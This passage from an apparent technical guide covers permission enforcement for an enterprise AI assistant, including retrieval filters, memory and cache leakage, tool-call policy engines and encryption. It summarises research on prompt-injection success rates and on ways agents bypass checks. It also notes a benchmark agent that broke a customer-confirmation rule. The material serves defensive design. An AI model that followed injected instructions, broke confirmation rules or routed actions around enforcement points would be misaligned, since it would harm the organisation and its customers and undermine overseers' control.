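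Han and colleagues found that a shared index with post-filtering is faster than partitioning when the user is allowed to read a large part of the data. For an auditor with access to 90% of the passages, the filter would remove only 2.5 of 25 candidates on average. A large organisation might therefore use both methods, with partitions for narrow roles and a shared index for broad ones.

The invented firm doesn't need HoneyBee or VEDA for speed, because a computer can search 10,000 passages very quickly. Storing its most sensitive data in a separate index is still useful. If the support assistant has no credentials for the index that holds salary reviews, a faulty filter can't expose them to the clerk. In its own example, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly recommends filtering during the search, checking the results again afterwards, and keeping the restricted class of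 documents in a separate namespace. However, answering an HR officer's question may require searching two indexes and merging the results.

### How much forbidden text reaches the results

Two statistics often appear in comparisons of early and late filtering. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, systems that retrieve first and filter afterwards still expose unauthorised context in 86.1% of queries, and row-level security reduced leakage from 0.2% to zero. The figures come from different papers and measure different things, so 86.1% and 0.2% can't be meaningfully compared.

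The 86.1% comes from Namboothiri's *Authorization-First Retrieval* (2026). Liu and colleagues' table of results shows that it counts unauthorised passages that the system retrieved, whether or not any of their content reached the user. A separate search of the answers for keywords from protected material found leaks at rates of 41.3% and 29.5%. All of these rates fell to zero when the system checked authorisation first. The 86.1% is therefore a good reason to keep forbidden passages in the database, but it does not mean that users saw forbidden text in 86.1% of answers.

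The other figure comes from Budigi and Sirigiri, who simulated errors in an application's filter over 1,000 queries. Two queries leaked (0.2%), a number that depends on how many errors they chose to simulate. None leaked when the database itself applied the restriction.

Budigi and Sirigiri attribute this to row-level filtering by the database engine. However, in the only query they print, the permission test is an ordinary condition that a developer has to write. Forgetting it in another query would expose every row, which is the error that true row-level security prevents. Their experiment gives better support for combining the steps in one query. With 50,000 documents, a search restricted by tenant and category typically took 0.46 milliseconds in a single database, compared with 1.77 milliseconds when the application combined results from two tables.

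Rates of exposure vary widely with the test. Liu and colleagues list another system, SENTINEL, for which exposure of unauthorised context was only 3.84% without its controls and zero with them, though sensitive material still appeared in 0.04% of answers. Results of zero also depend on correct permission labels, and filters that infer permissions from language leak more. One such filter's recall fell from 99% to 74% when users didn't name the project they were asking about.

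### Databases queried by field

Many of the clerk's questions can't be answered by a passage of text. If she asks how many refunds a customer named Jansen is waiting for, the assistant has to query the refund database. Usually the model writes the query in a database language such as SQL, other software runs it, and the model explains the result.

*Beyond Document Retrieval* (Ahmed, 2026) separates three permission checks for such systems. The entity check determines whether the clerk may see this customer's records. The data check determines whether her role may use refund data. The field check determines which details the system must hide, such as Jansen's bank account number. Software outside the model should enforce all three.

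Most of these checks must happen before the query runs. If the clerk asks for the average salary in finance, the answer is a single number calculated from rows she isn't allowed to read, so filtering forbidden rows out of the result would remove nothing. Row-level security would limit the calculation to rows she is allowed to read, but the average could then mislead her if she doesn't know that most of the rows are missing. When a user is allowed to see only part of the data, Ahmed recommends that the system refuse, return the permitted part with an explanation, or ask for a narrower question.

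A request for clarification can also disclose information. If three customers are named Jansen and the clerk may see only two of them, asking her to choose among all three would reveal that the third exists. The system should therefore apply her permissions before it offers her a choice.

Ahmed tested these ideas with 21 questions, four roles and two invented data sources. An agent that turned each question directly into a query broke the access policy seven times and gave eight confident wrong answers. An agent that checked permissions, identified the right customer or other entity, and validated the query never broke the policy or gave a confident wrong answer. On questions that both agents answered, each was right 90% of the time, so the improvement came from the checks rather than better queries.

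This is a small test, and it leaves out an important source of error because both agents received questions that other software had already interpreted correctly. In practice, a model might identify the wrong customer or type of data. The checks could then approve a query that the clerk is allowed to make but did not intend.

### Following links between documents

Some retrieval systems store a graph of connections between people, suppliers, projects and documents. They find a relevant passage and then follow its links to related material. For example, when the clerk asks about a late parcel, the system might find a passage she is allowed to read that mentions a delivery company. It could then follow a link from that company to its contract with the finance department, which she is not allowed to read.

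The system can reach forbidden material this way without an attacker, because departments often share suppliers and customers. Checking the first passage isn't enough, since the forbidden material appears only when the system follows a link from it to another item. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a defence that checks authorisation at every hop between items. Liu and colleagues report that it reduced the measured risk of leakage from 0.95 to zero on three document collections. They add that defences for this kind of search remain vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the permission labels are wrong.

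The link may need its own permission. If the graph connects an employee to a disciplinary case, the connection reveals something sensitive even when the clerk can't open the case file.

### Conversation memory and shared caches

An assistant may also retrieve information from earlier conversations. If it has stored facts from conversations with HR staff, it could retrieve one to answer the clerk's question even though she can't access the original document.

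*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) tested this risk with 100,000 sets of context assembled from stored memories without access limits. Of these, 82% contained at least one forbidden item. Two designs that check permission before ranking the memories together produced 200,000 sets, none of which contained a forbidden item. According to the paper, this follows from the design, so the test mainly confirms that the software worked as intended.

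The check also lost no useful results. The two designs found more of the information that users were entitled to than unrestricted search did. They also did better than keeping each conversation's memory separate, which prevents leaks but makes the assistant forget what the same user told it in earlier conversations. Post-filtering performed equally well here, unlike in Arceo and Narsing's test, because there were only eight irrelevant items and the search returned 20. This would not hold for a large memory.

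Permissions can also change after the assistant has stored something. A clerk who used to work in HR may have old conversations that quote salary reviews. Arceo and Narsing warn that long conversations keep earlier material without a new permission check at each turn. The firm can store the source's permissions with each memory and check them whenever the assistant uses that memory. A summary drawn from several sources should be available only to people who may read all of them.

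Cloud Security Alliance's *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces Authorization Must Follow the Audience* points out that in shared conversations, systems check access at retrieval but not at output. Limiting answers to data that every reader is allowed to see therefore protects a saved answer only if the software applies that limit again when it displays the answer.

Caches create a similar problem. To save time and money, a system may store an answer or a tool's result and reuse it when somebody asks the same question. Arceo and Narsing mention cached tool results as one way data can cross between tenants. If the head of HR asks about pay rises and the clerk later asks the same question, a cache that compares only the questions would give the clerk the answer meant for HR. The filter would never run, because the system would not perform a search.

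The firm can prevent this by storing each answer with the permissions used to produce it and reusing it only for people with the same permissions. With 36 combinations of department, region and clearance, it might have to store 36 versions of one answer, so the cache would save less work. Answers based only on documents open to all staff, such as the returns policy, need just one version. The system must also delete a stored answer when somebody restricts a document it was based on.

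### Knowledge in the model's weights

A retrieval filter controls what enters the prompt but has no effect on what the model learned in training. Arceo and Narsing exclude this knowledge from their guarantee, because a model may repeat something from its training data whatever the filter does. ARBITER's comparison filter sometimes failed to keep spells secret because the model had learned them in training.

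A model can recall a firm's salary reviews only if it was trained on the firm's data. If the firm trains a shared model on its mail and files, perhaps to teach it the firm's style, anything in them could reach anyone who uses the model, and document-level permissions would not apply. The safest rule is to train a shared model only on material that all its users may read.

An organisation that needs to train on restricted data could give each group its own model, but Arceo and Narsing consider this too expensive at scale. *Privacy Conductor* mentions a cheaper alternative called Permissioned LLMs, which trains a separate adapter for each area of access. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a shared model behaves. The system would load the HR adapter only for people with access to the HR files.

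This makes access depend on which adapter is used, so ordinary code should choose the adapter based on the user's verified identity. The adapter files also need protection. Liu and colleagues describe research in which attackers tried to reconstruct documents that had been converted into adapter weights. An adapter trained on salary reviews should therefore have the same access restrictions as the reviews.

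### Permitted facts that reveal a forbidden one

A filter checks passages one at a time, but several permitted passages can together reveal something forbidden. Suppose the clerk may read two budget summaries, the first showing annual pay for the support team of 480,000 euros for 12 people and the second showing 438,000 euros for 11. She may also read a notice that Maria has left the team. If nothing else changed, the clerk can work out that Maria earned 42,000 euros without access to any salary record.

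People could always make such calculations, but an assistant can gather all three passages and do the subtraction in response to one question. The answer would disclose a salary even though every permission check would return the correct result.

The firm can prevent the cases it anticipates. It could restrict one of the two summaries, publish only rounded team totals, or treat totals for small groups as salary data. But it can't review every combination. The clerk's 200 passages form 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three, and she may already know some of the missing facts from talking to colleagues.

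## Checking each action before it runs

Retrieval filters limit what the assistant can read, but not what it does. If the assistant refunds the wrong customer, the firm loses money even if the clerk was allowed to read every passage in the prompt. The firm therefore also has to check each tool call the model requests before any software runs it.

### From request to refund

For a refund, the check has six steps:

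1. The model proposes a refund of 90 euros on order 4821.
2. An enforcement point outside the model intercepts the call before it reaches the payment system.
3. The enforcement point reads the identities of the clerk and the assistant from the signed token, and the tool's name and arguments (here, the order number and the amount) from the call. It looks up the order and its case in the firm's records.
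4. The decision point applies the rules and returns one of three answers: permit, refuse or ask a person.
5. The enforcement point records the decision, the rule that produced it and the facts it used.
6. If the answer was to permit the call, the payment system issues the refund. The enforcement point adds the result to the record, because later checks may need it.

The lookup in the third step is necessary because the model may have taken the order number from a customer's e-mail. The lookup uses the ticket system to check that order 4821 belongs to an open case, rather than relying on the model's output.

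When the software refuses a call, it can tell the model what was wrong. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a system from Google researchers that identifies which argument in the call broke the rule. In tests on long tasks, agents resolved 84% of blocked calls within one retry. On short tasks, agents followed only 17 of 54 refusals with a permitted call, mostly because the system had refused the one action the task required.

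### The refund rule

The clerk may refund up to 200 euros, and the assistant's own limit is 100. The firm combines the two limits as follows:

| Refund | Order belongs to an open case | No open case |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 euros | Run it | Refuse |
| Over 100 and up to 200 euros | Ask the clerk | Refuse |
| Over 200 euros | Refuse | Refuse |

The clerk and the assistant may both issue refunds of up to 100 euros. Only the clerk may issue refunds between 100 and 200 euros, so the assistant needs her approval for each one. Her approval isn't enough for a refund above 200 euros, because she couldn't issue it herself.

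*Trident* (2026) uses a similar arrangement. An administrator's policy limits what the user can do in any task, and a model uses the user's request to write a narrower limit for the agent. An approved call can exceed the agent's limit but never the administrator's policy.

In Cedar, the firm could write one rule for the assistant and one for the clerk:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"Assistant",
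  action == Action::"IssueRefund",
  resource
)
when {
  resource.caseOpen &&
  (context.amountInCents <= 10000 || context.clerkApproved)
};

permit (
  principal in Role::"SupportClerk",
  action == Action::"IssueRefund",
  resource
)
when {
  context.amountInCents <= principal.refundLimitInCents
};
```

The resource is the order. As with reading, the enforcement point sends one request for the assistant and one for the clerk, and both must succeed. The amounts are in cents because Cedar has no floating-point numbers. The AWS documentation page *Limitations* recommends Cedar's decimal type for fractions with up to four decimal places.

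Cedar can only permit or deny, so the enforcement point needs an extra step to decide when to ask the clerk. It first sends the requests with clerkApproved set to false. If Cedar denies them, the enforcement point sends them again with the value set to true. If Cedar would then permit the refund, the enforcement point asks the clerk. Otherwise, it refuses the refund. This avoids asking her about refunds that her approval couldn't authorise. The model must never set clerkApproved.

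AWS sells a check of this kind, which became generally available on 3 March, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway between agents and their tools intercepts each call and evaluates it against Cedar rules, which security staff can change without editing the agent's code. The product also logs every decision, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

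A rule can easily differ from its description. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a rule that lets only one user process refunds, with a limit of "$500 or less". The printed rule requires an amount below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly 500 dollars. The invented firm should test its own rule with refunds of 100 euros, 100.01 euros, 200 euros and 200.01 euros. AWS also offers a mode that logs what a rule would decide without enforcing it. The firm could use such a mode to find out which of a week's real refunds a new rule would have refused.

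### Ten refunds of 90 euros

Suppose the assistant issues ten refunds of 90 euros each, on ten orders with open cases. Each refund is within the assistant's limit, so all ten run, and the assistant refunds 900 euros without anyone's approval.

A rule that considers each request separately can't prevent this. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) reports a test with a series of 500 requests that were each valid on their own. A checker without memory approved all of them, while one that took earlier requests into account let only 2 run without review.

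The firm therefore needs a limit on the session total. If r₁ to rₖ are the refunds in a session, including the one now requested, the assistant may proceed without approval only if

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ ≤ 300.

Three refunds of 90 euros come to 270, so they run. A fourth would bring the total to 360, so the software asks the clerk.

AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules of this kind in Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar. These rules can count earlier actions, add up amounts or require that an event has already happened. One example permits a sale of shares only if somebody approved a sale of the same stock, in the same quantity, within the previous hour. Because the quantity must match, an approval for one sale can't authorise a larger one. But as printed, the rule would permit a second identical sale within the hour, so a firm that wants each approval to cover only one sale needs a further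 condition.

AWS warns that each total covers a single session, and that the caller supplies the session's identifier. A new session starts from zero, so with a session limit of 300 euros, refunds can still exceed 300 euros in a day across several sessions. Adding or changing a history rule also ends active sessions, and their replacements start with an empty history. No condition can use history more than 24 hours old.

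The payment system is a better place for longer-term limits, such as a daily total for each clerk and a rule that refunds on an order can't exceed its price. The enforcement point should reserve each amount against the total as soon as it permits the refund. If it adds the refund only after the payment is complete, it could approve ten simultaneous requests while the total is still zero.

### The order of steps and separation of duties

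A firm can also require that actions happen in a certain order. *Concordat* (2026) gives the example of an airline whose agent must describe any change to a booking and get the customer's explicit agreement before making it. Most agent software puts such a rule in the prompt and gives the model every tool at every turn. *Concordat* instead makes each tool available only at certain stages of the conversation and reserves some steps for a person. In tests on airline tasks, including a version that put the agent under pressure, a standard agent broke the confirmation rule with two models. The *Concordat* agent never broke it and completed a comparable share of tasks.

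*AgentGuard*, the attribute-based system whose client intercepts tool calls, also supports rules that span several steps. A rule can refer to the agent's identity, the tool and its arguments, the address data would be sent to and the session's history. It can allow a call, deny it or send it to a person for review. Administrators can write rules in a policy language or fill in forms, and a screen shows which rules matched each call. This makes *AgentGuard* relatively easy to adopt, but the paper compares it with other systems only by features and reports no attack or task success rates, so its effectiveness is unknown.

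The firm can also use a refund's history to enforce separation of duties. For a refund above 200 euros, a clerk could submit a proposal in the payment system for a supervisor to approve. The rule would look up who proposed the refund and reject any approval from that person, including one sent through an agent.

When the clerk approves a refund between 100 and 200 euros, which is within her own limit, she is confirming that the assistant understood what she wanted. Nobody else examines the refund, so this step gives little protection against a dishonest clerk.

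### Tool names, arguments and resources

The simplest rules list the tools an agent may use. They are easy to review, but they let an agent with access to the refund tool refund any order for any amount. Rules on a tool's arguments can limit the amount or the recipient. Rules on resources apply to the order or customer record, whichever tool the agent uses to reach it.

Tiffany and colleagues measured how much the finer rules add. In their system, before the agent starts, a model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions and writes a policy for that task. It reads no e-mails or web pages at that stage, so text in them can't influence the policy. The policy specifies the permitted sequences of calls and can compare a call's arguments with earlier results. If a user asks the agent to refund whoever sent money last week, the agent must first list the transactions. It can then send money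 only to a sender on that list, and only in the amount received.

The researchers compared this with a list of permitted tools, which a model also wrote for each task. They assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely and asked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. The table shows the share of attacks each policy blocked.

| Test | Permitted tool names | *Sapien* |
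|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: short tasks, 949 attacks, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon: 20 long tasks, 40 attacks, four models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |
| Toolathlon: all 108 tasks, 212 attacks, one model | 32.4% | 64.6% |

Lists of tool names did well on AgentDojo because many of its attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't. The researchers designed their Toolathlon attacks to use the task's own tools, and the lists stopped at most about a third of them. The firm's case is closer to Toolathlon, since its assistant needs the refund tool for legitimate work. Some of the difference may be due to the second attempt that the model writing *Sapien*'s policies had to correct its draft.

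The finer rules slightly reduced the number of tasks agents completed. On AgentDojo, agents with *Sapien* completed 1 to 5 fewer of the 97 tasks than agents without a policy. On the 20 long tasks, they succeeded in 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 for agents without a policy. The rules had a larger effect on speed, as an average short task took 66 to 144 seconds instead of 12 to 62. Writing the policy took most of the extra time, while each fixed check took less than a millisecond. A firm that writes its refund rule in advance would avoid most of that delay.

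More than 80% of the attacks that *Sapien* failed to block depended on the meaning of text. An agent may have permission to write a particular file, for example, but a fixed rule can't check whether the file's contents are honest.

### Permissions on resources: AC4A

An agent might be able to reach the same order through two refund tools and a payment website. If the firm writes separate rules for each tool, it needs several versions of each rule and may forget one. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) instead attaches permissions to the resource, here the order.

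An application arranges its resources in a tree. A calendar might have years, which contain months, which contain days. A permission combines a part of the tree with an action, such as reading June 2026. Permission for a month includes all its days, but permission to read doesn't include permission to create events.

When an agent calls a programming interface, a function written by the application's developer works out which permissions the call needs. AC4A then subtracts the permissions the agent has:

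resource_difference(Need, Have) → Remaining.

For each action, AC4A subtracts every permission the agent holds from the access the call requires, and allows the call only if nothing remains. If an agent asks to read events from 1 January to 15 February but has permission only for January, 15 days remain and AC4A refuses the call. The firm could build a similar tree of customers and their orders, and give the assistant permission to refund only the order attached to the current case.

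For an agent that uses a web browser, a configuration file links parts of each page to resources and actions. Before the agent receives the page, AC4A puts a dark box over the parts the agent may not use. An agent that has permission to read a calendar but not to create events sees the dates but no usable "save" button.

Sharma and Grossman tested AC4A in two case studies, a tic-tac-toe game with a protected history and a flight booking that involved Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. AC4A blocked an agent with permission for June from seeing July, and it prevented a booking until the user gave permission for that flight. The mechanism worked in these cases, but the case studies give no attack or task success rates, so they can't be compared with the results for *Sapien*.

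The main practical problem is keeping the links between resources and software correct. The researchers wrote a working configuration for Outlook Calendar without Microsoft's help, but a redesign of the page could break it. Page elements with no entry in the configuration stay visible, contrary to the principle of fail-safe defaults. If a developer's function lists only January for a call that also reads February, AC4A cannot detect the error.

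AC4A also can't yet compare amounts. To allow purchases under 200 dollars, a developer has to define them as a separate type of resource. So the firm would still need rules on arguments to enforce its refund limits, even if it used AC4A to restrict the assistant to the right order.

### Rules that narrow during a task: Progent

When the clerk asks the assistant to deal with Jansen's complaint, the software may not yet have identified the order. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules as the agent gathers information. A model writes the first set from the user's request. Each rule allows or forbids a tool, with conditions on its arguments, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows. At first, the rules might let the assistant refund any order with an open case. After the assistant reads Jansen's case, the model can propose limiting refunds to order 4821.

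The proposed change could be harmful, because the model may have read an e-mail with hidden instructions. *Progent* therefore uses a logic program, called an SMT solver, to compare the old rules P with the new rules P′. If A(P) is the set of all calls that P allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that every call allowed by the new rules was already allowed by the old ones. Any other change needs approval, even if it removes ten permissions and adds only one.

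Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo and on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks in ten settings. Both the agent and the rule writer used GPT-4o. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without *Progent* and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The researchers report that agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. In these tests, the system automatically approved every proposed expansion, to represent a careless user. Three types of attack aimed at the rule updates raised the success rate only slightly.

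Most of the protection came from the first set of rules. When those rules were never updated, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2.5% of the time. Many of the remaining failures on Agent Security Bench involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Handwritten rules reduced the attack success rate on that benchmark to zero, which suggests that a firm with a small, stable set of tools should write its own rules.

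*Progent* can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs. For this reason, Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks that led the agent to choose a different legitimate hotel. A false complaint that results in a 90-euro refund on the right order would be similar.

### Rules about what came before a call: SEAgent

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which uses mandatory access control, meaning that a central policy applies regardless of what individual users or programs would allow. SEAgent records the flow of information between users, agents, tools and databases as a graph. Each tool has five labels, including whether it reads or changes data, how sensitive the operation is and whether its output is trusted. Each rule describes a path through the graph and determines whether SEAgent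 allows the call, denies it or asks the user.

One rule denies any moderately or highly sensitive change after an agent uses an external tool whose output is untrusted. Another prevents an unverified agent from using a sensitive tool through a trusted agent, which is the confused deputy problem. In a case study, SEAgent stopped a third-party search agent from getting a smart-lock agent to open a door.

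With these rules, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo or on InjecAgent, another set of tests. Without protection, 39.14% of the AgentDojo attacks had succeeded. Ji and colleagues measured ordinary task performance on a different test, API-Bank, which has 52 tools. They scored how often the agent's calls and arguments matched the correct ones:

| Tools needed | Without SEAgent | With SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
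| One | 70.33% | 74.73% |
| Two | 79.27% | 71.34% |
| Three or more | 63.43% | 67.91% |

SEAgent wrongly blocked only two of these tasks, but the test left out the component that carries information from one request to the next. In a second version of the test that included it, the score on two-tool tasks fell from 74.39% to 50.00%. Ji and colleagues call the overall fall from 72.97% to 68.29% modest, but the larger fall on two-tool tasks should concern firms whose tasks often need two tools. The researchers did not enforce the rules in their test with several cooperating agents, so its good results don't show how enforcement would affect task performance.

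The zero attack rate also depends on correct labels. A model proposed the labels, people checked them, and they don't change while the system runs. SEAgent allows any call that matches no rule.

The first rule would be too strict for the firm. Its assistant reads customers' mail, which is external and untrusted, and then issues refunds, which are sensitive changes, so SEAgent would deny almost every refund the clerk needs. The firm could change the rule from "deny" to "ask", but then the clerk would have to approve even the smallest refund.

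### What approvals catch, and what wears people down

A person can catch mistakes that no rule covers. Suppose the clerk asked the assistant to refund a delivery charge, but it proposes to refund the whole 140-euro order. The order has an open case and the amount is within her limit, so the rules allow it. The clerk will notice the mistake if she reads the request. She may also know that the customer has already accepted a replacement by phone.

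The approval screen should show the customer, the order, the amount and any earlier refunds, all taken from the firm's records. If it shows only the model's summary, a false statement in an e-mail could mislead first the model and then the clerk. The clerk's approval should apply only to the refund on the screen, and the software should check the rules again before paying, because somebody may have closed the case since the approval.

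NIST's warning that people approve frequent requests without reading them applies here too. If the clerk receives 40 requests a day and one in 500 is wrong, she will see a wrong one about every 12 or 13 working days, after approving hundreds of correct ones. If the assistant also asked for approval before every search and every e-mail it opened, she would receive far more requests, and the wrong refund would be even harder to notice.

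In the *Progent* experiments, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded when a careful person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, and 1.0% succeeded when the system approved everything. The first result assumes a reviewer who never grants unrestricted use of a payment tool and always rejects a malicious address. A tired clerk's results would probably fall between the two. Because the range is small, most of the protection in this test came from the fixed rules, and the firm should design its own check to rely mainly on fixed rules too.

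People are also more likely to read requests carefully when they receive fewer of them. In *Progent*, only 6% of rule updates needed approval, because the software accepted the others, which reduced access. *Sapien* returns refusals to the agent instead of the user. It blocked an average of 2.16 calls per long task, and the agent soon corrected most of them, so sending them all to a person would have wasted much of that person's attention. The firm could likewise let the assistant correct a mistyped order number and ask the clerk only about refunds she has the authority to approve.

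Some shortcuts reduce the number of requests by removing protection. SEAgent lets users choose to always allow a pattern, so one careless click creates a permanent exception. In AC4A's automatic mode, a model grants whatever permissions the agent lacks. Sharma and Grossman describe this mode as "not secure at all" beyond the log it keeps, and recommend it only for experiments or where a later audit is enough.

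### Routes that bypass the check

A check can stop only the actions that pass through it. Tiffany and colleagues' results assume that no tool call can bypass *Sapien*. *Progent* can run as a separate proxy server, which requires no changes to the agent's code, but the proxy can't check tools built into the agent itself. In AWS's product, the history rules don't cover requests between a gateway and an agent's runtime when the two are in different accounts or regions. If another company's software sits in the middle of a chain, the developer has to make it pass on the token that links the agent's actions.

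A tool that can do many things weakens the check, even when every call is checked. A rule can easily limit the amount in a refund tool, but it can't reliably determine what an arbitrary program will do. Tiffany and colleagues therefore removed a tool that could run any Python code from the Toolathlon tests, and restricted the agent's terminal commands. The firm's refund tool should similarly accept only an order number and an amount.

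The assistant also shouldn't hold a password or key for the payment system. If only the enforcement point has that credential, a call that avoids the check can't issue a refund. The payment system should still apply the clerk's 200-euro limit itself, in case somebody later connects another program to it.

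## What encryption adds and where it stops

Permission checks work only when requests pass through the firm's software. A thief who copies a backup of the search index can read its 10,000 passages without going through an enforcement point. Encryption protects against this by converting readable data, called plaintext, into a form that can't be read without a secret key.

An organisation can encrypt data in storage, in transit over a network, and while a computer processes it. Each kind of encryption keeps out different people.

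| Encryption | Whom it keeps out | Who can still read the data |
|---|---|---|
| In storage | Someone who steals a disk or backup without the key | The running database and anyone it answers |
| In transit | Someone who intercepts network traffic | The systems at both ends |
| During use | The operator of the computer and other programs on it | The program that does the work and anyone who receives its output |

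Cloud services usually encrypt stored data and network traffic as standard. Encryption during use is less common and costs more.

Encryption doesn't replace authorisation. A language model needs readable text, so software must decrypt the retrieved passages before the assistant can answer. If the assistant is allowed to decrypt the whole index, it can give the model a salary review whether the clerk or the head of HR asks the question. Only the permission rules treat the two users differently. Liu and colleagues similarly note that encrypting embeddings protects the database but doesn't stop a model from quoting the passages it receives.

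### Who holds the keys

If the firm encrypts the whole index with one key, anyone who obtains that key can read everything. The firm could instead use one key for each department and a fourth for the passages they all share. A key management service, which stores keys and records their use, would release the HR key only for requests from HR staff. If a faulty filter then selected a salary review for the clerk, the assistant could not decrypt it. Suppliers that serve many companies can also use a separate key for each customer, so one stolen key exposes only one customer's data.

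Releasing a key is an access decision, so the key management service must apply the same rules and use the same verified identities as the index. Separate keys add little protection if the assistant's own account can use all of them. Ordinary search software needs unencrypted embeddings in memory, so departments that share a running index share this exposure even if different keys protect their stored files.

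How much an organisation protects its cloud data from an assistant by controlling the encryption keys depends on whether the provider's software can still use them. Customer Key, or a root key the customer supplies, gives the customer more control over the keys but doesn't restrict Copilot. Microsoft's services can still process the data, and Microsoft confirms that Copilot can return it.

Microsoft's *What is Double Key Encryption (DKE)?* describes a stricter arrangement in which opening a document requires two keys, one stored in Microsoft's cloud and one that the customer controls. Copilot can't read such a document, even while the user has it open in a current version of Office. In older versions, Microsoft's services may be able to read an open document unless an administrator turns off the features that analyse content.

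The customer also gives up search, joint editing in a web browser, searches for legal evidence, and mail rules that scan attachments for malware. Microsoft therefore suggests Double Key Encryption only for an organisation's most sensitive data, which it puts at about 5% of the total. The firm could use it for board papers that no assistant should read, but it would be a poor choice for salary reviews if HR staff want the assistant's help with them.

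An organisation can also delete encrypted data by destroying the key. This is useful for backups, because every encrypted copy becomes unreadable at once and nobody has to find them all. But if all HR files share a key, the organisation can't delete one former employee's file this way without losing the others, so each employee's file needs its own key. Destroying a key doesn't affect copies made after decryption, such as cached answers and stored conversations.

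### Documents that carry usage rights

Encryption can also limit what people do with a document after they open it. In Microsoft's system, a sensitivity label can encrypt a file and grant each authorised person particular usage rights, such as viewing, copying text or forwarding.

Copilot can summarise an encrypted document only if the user has both the VIEW right and the EXTRACT right, which allows copying text. If the clerk has only VIEW, Copilot can still give her a link to the document. Microsoft applies the same rule to Copilot Cowork. The table compares this with other kinds of protection.

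| Protection on the item | What Copilot can do |
|---|---|
| Encryption that grants VIEW and EXTRACT | Summarise it |
| Encryption that grants only VIEW | Link to it |
| Customer Key | Use it for anyone with permission |
| Double Key Encryption | Nothing |
| A password | Nothing, unless the user has the file open in the same program |
| S/MIME, an older standard for encrypted mail | Nothing |

An administrator can easily grant EXTRACT by accident, because the default permission level for an encrypting label includes it. Outlook's "Encrypt-Only" option also includes it, but "Do Not Forward" doesn't. The person who encrypts a file always keeps every right, so they can't use this method to hide the file from their own Copilot.

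Microsoft also documents several exceptions. In the Edge browser, Copilot can use encrypted content from the active tab even if the user lacks EXTRACT, unless the organisation applies data loss prevention there. If somebody encrypts a document separately from its label, Copilot Chat may return its contents to a user who has only VIEW.

Channel Agent, an assistant for group conversations in Teams, checks the access rights of the person who asks but not those of the other members, so it can summarise a document for people who aren't allowed to open it. Microsoft warns the person asking, and administrators can turn the agent off. Encrypting the document doesn't solve this problem, which is the same as the one in South's example of the chief financial officer's agent.

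### Attribute-based encryption

Usage rights depend on a service that checks who the user is. *Ciphertext-Policy Attribute-Based Encryption* (Bethencourt, Sahai and Waters, 2007) addresses the risk that anyone who compromises a trusted server can get the data. Its method builds the access rule into the encrypted file. An authority gives each person a private key based on their attributes, and the key can decrypt a file only if those attributes satisfy the file's rule.

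Suppose the firm expands abroad and encrypts a tax report under this rule:

(finance AND EU) OR auditor.

| Who tries to open the report | Result |
|---|---|
| A finance employee in the EU | Opens |
| An auditor in the US | Opens |
| A finance employee in the US | Fails |
| A support employee in the EU | Fails |
| The last two employees, using both their keys | Fails |

The two employees in the final row have "finance" and "EU" between them, but they can't combine their keys because the authority builds different random values into each person's key. Cryptographers call this collusion resistance.

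Organisations rarely use attribute-based encryption for everyday documents, even though it seems well suited to attribute-based access control. The main difficulty is withdrawing access. In an ordinary system, an administrator removes "finance" from an employee's record, and the employee's next request fails. With attribute-based encryption, the employee already holds a key that can decrypt files without a new access check. Cancelling the attribute itself would affect everyone else in finance.

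One remedy is to include a time period in the rule, such as "December 2026", and issue new keys every month. An employee who leaves on 2 December can still open new files until the end of the month. Daily periods would shorten this delay, but the firm would have to issue up to 600 new keys a day. An expired key would also open any encrypted files from its period that the employee had kept.

Another drawback is that the authority can create a key for any set of attributes, so whoever controls it can read everything. The rule can also use only attributes in people's keys, so the method is unsuitable for facts that change, such as whether a customer's case is open. The method works better where many computers must decrypt data without consulting a central server, and at least one large network operator uses it to protect its customers' keys. For the firm's assistant, an ordinary decision point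 is simpler, and the model would receive plain text either way.

### Embeddings as sensitive data

Software can partly reconstruct a passage from its embedding, so it is a mistake to protect the embedding less carefully than the passage. An organisation may do so because an embedding looks like a meaningless list of numbers.

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested three embedding models on five kinds of text, with 800 samples of each. From the embeddings of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general prompts exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. For Mistral's commercial model, the figures were 31.6% and 18.5%.

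These texts were only 60 to 80 characters long, and the health-related prompts were questions and requests rather than medical records. Many may have used stock phrases that are easy to guess. Longer passages are harder to recover. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), which repeated an earlier study, measured recovery with BLEU, a 0-to-100 score of how closely the wording of two texts matches. Reconstructions scored about 45 to 55 on a collection of texts averaging 73 tokens (words or parts of words), but 8 to 15 on news articles averaging 128.

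Even a poor reconstruction of a passage from its embedding can contain a name or a diagnosis, so the firm should give each embedding the same access restrictions, encryption and deletion date as its passage.

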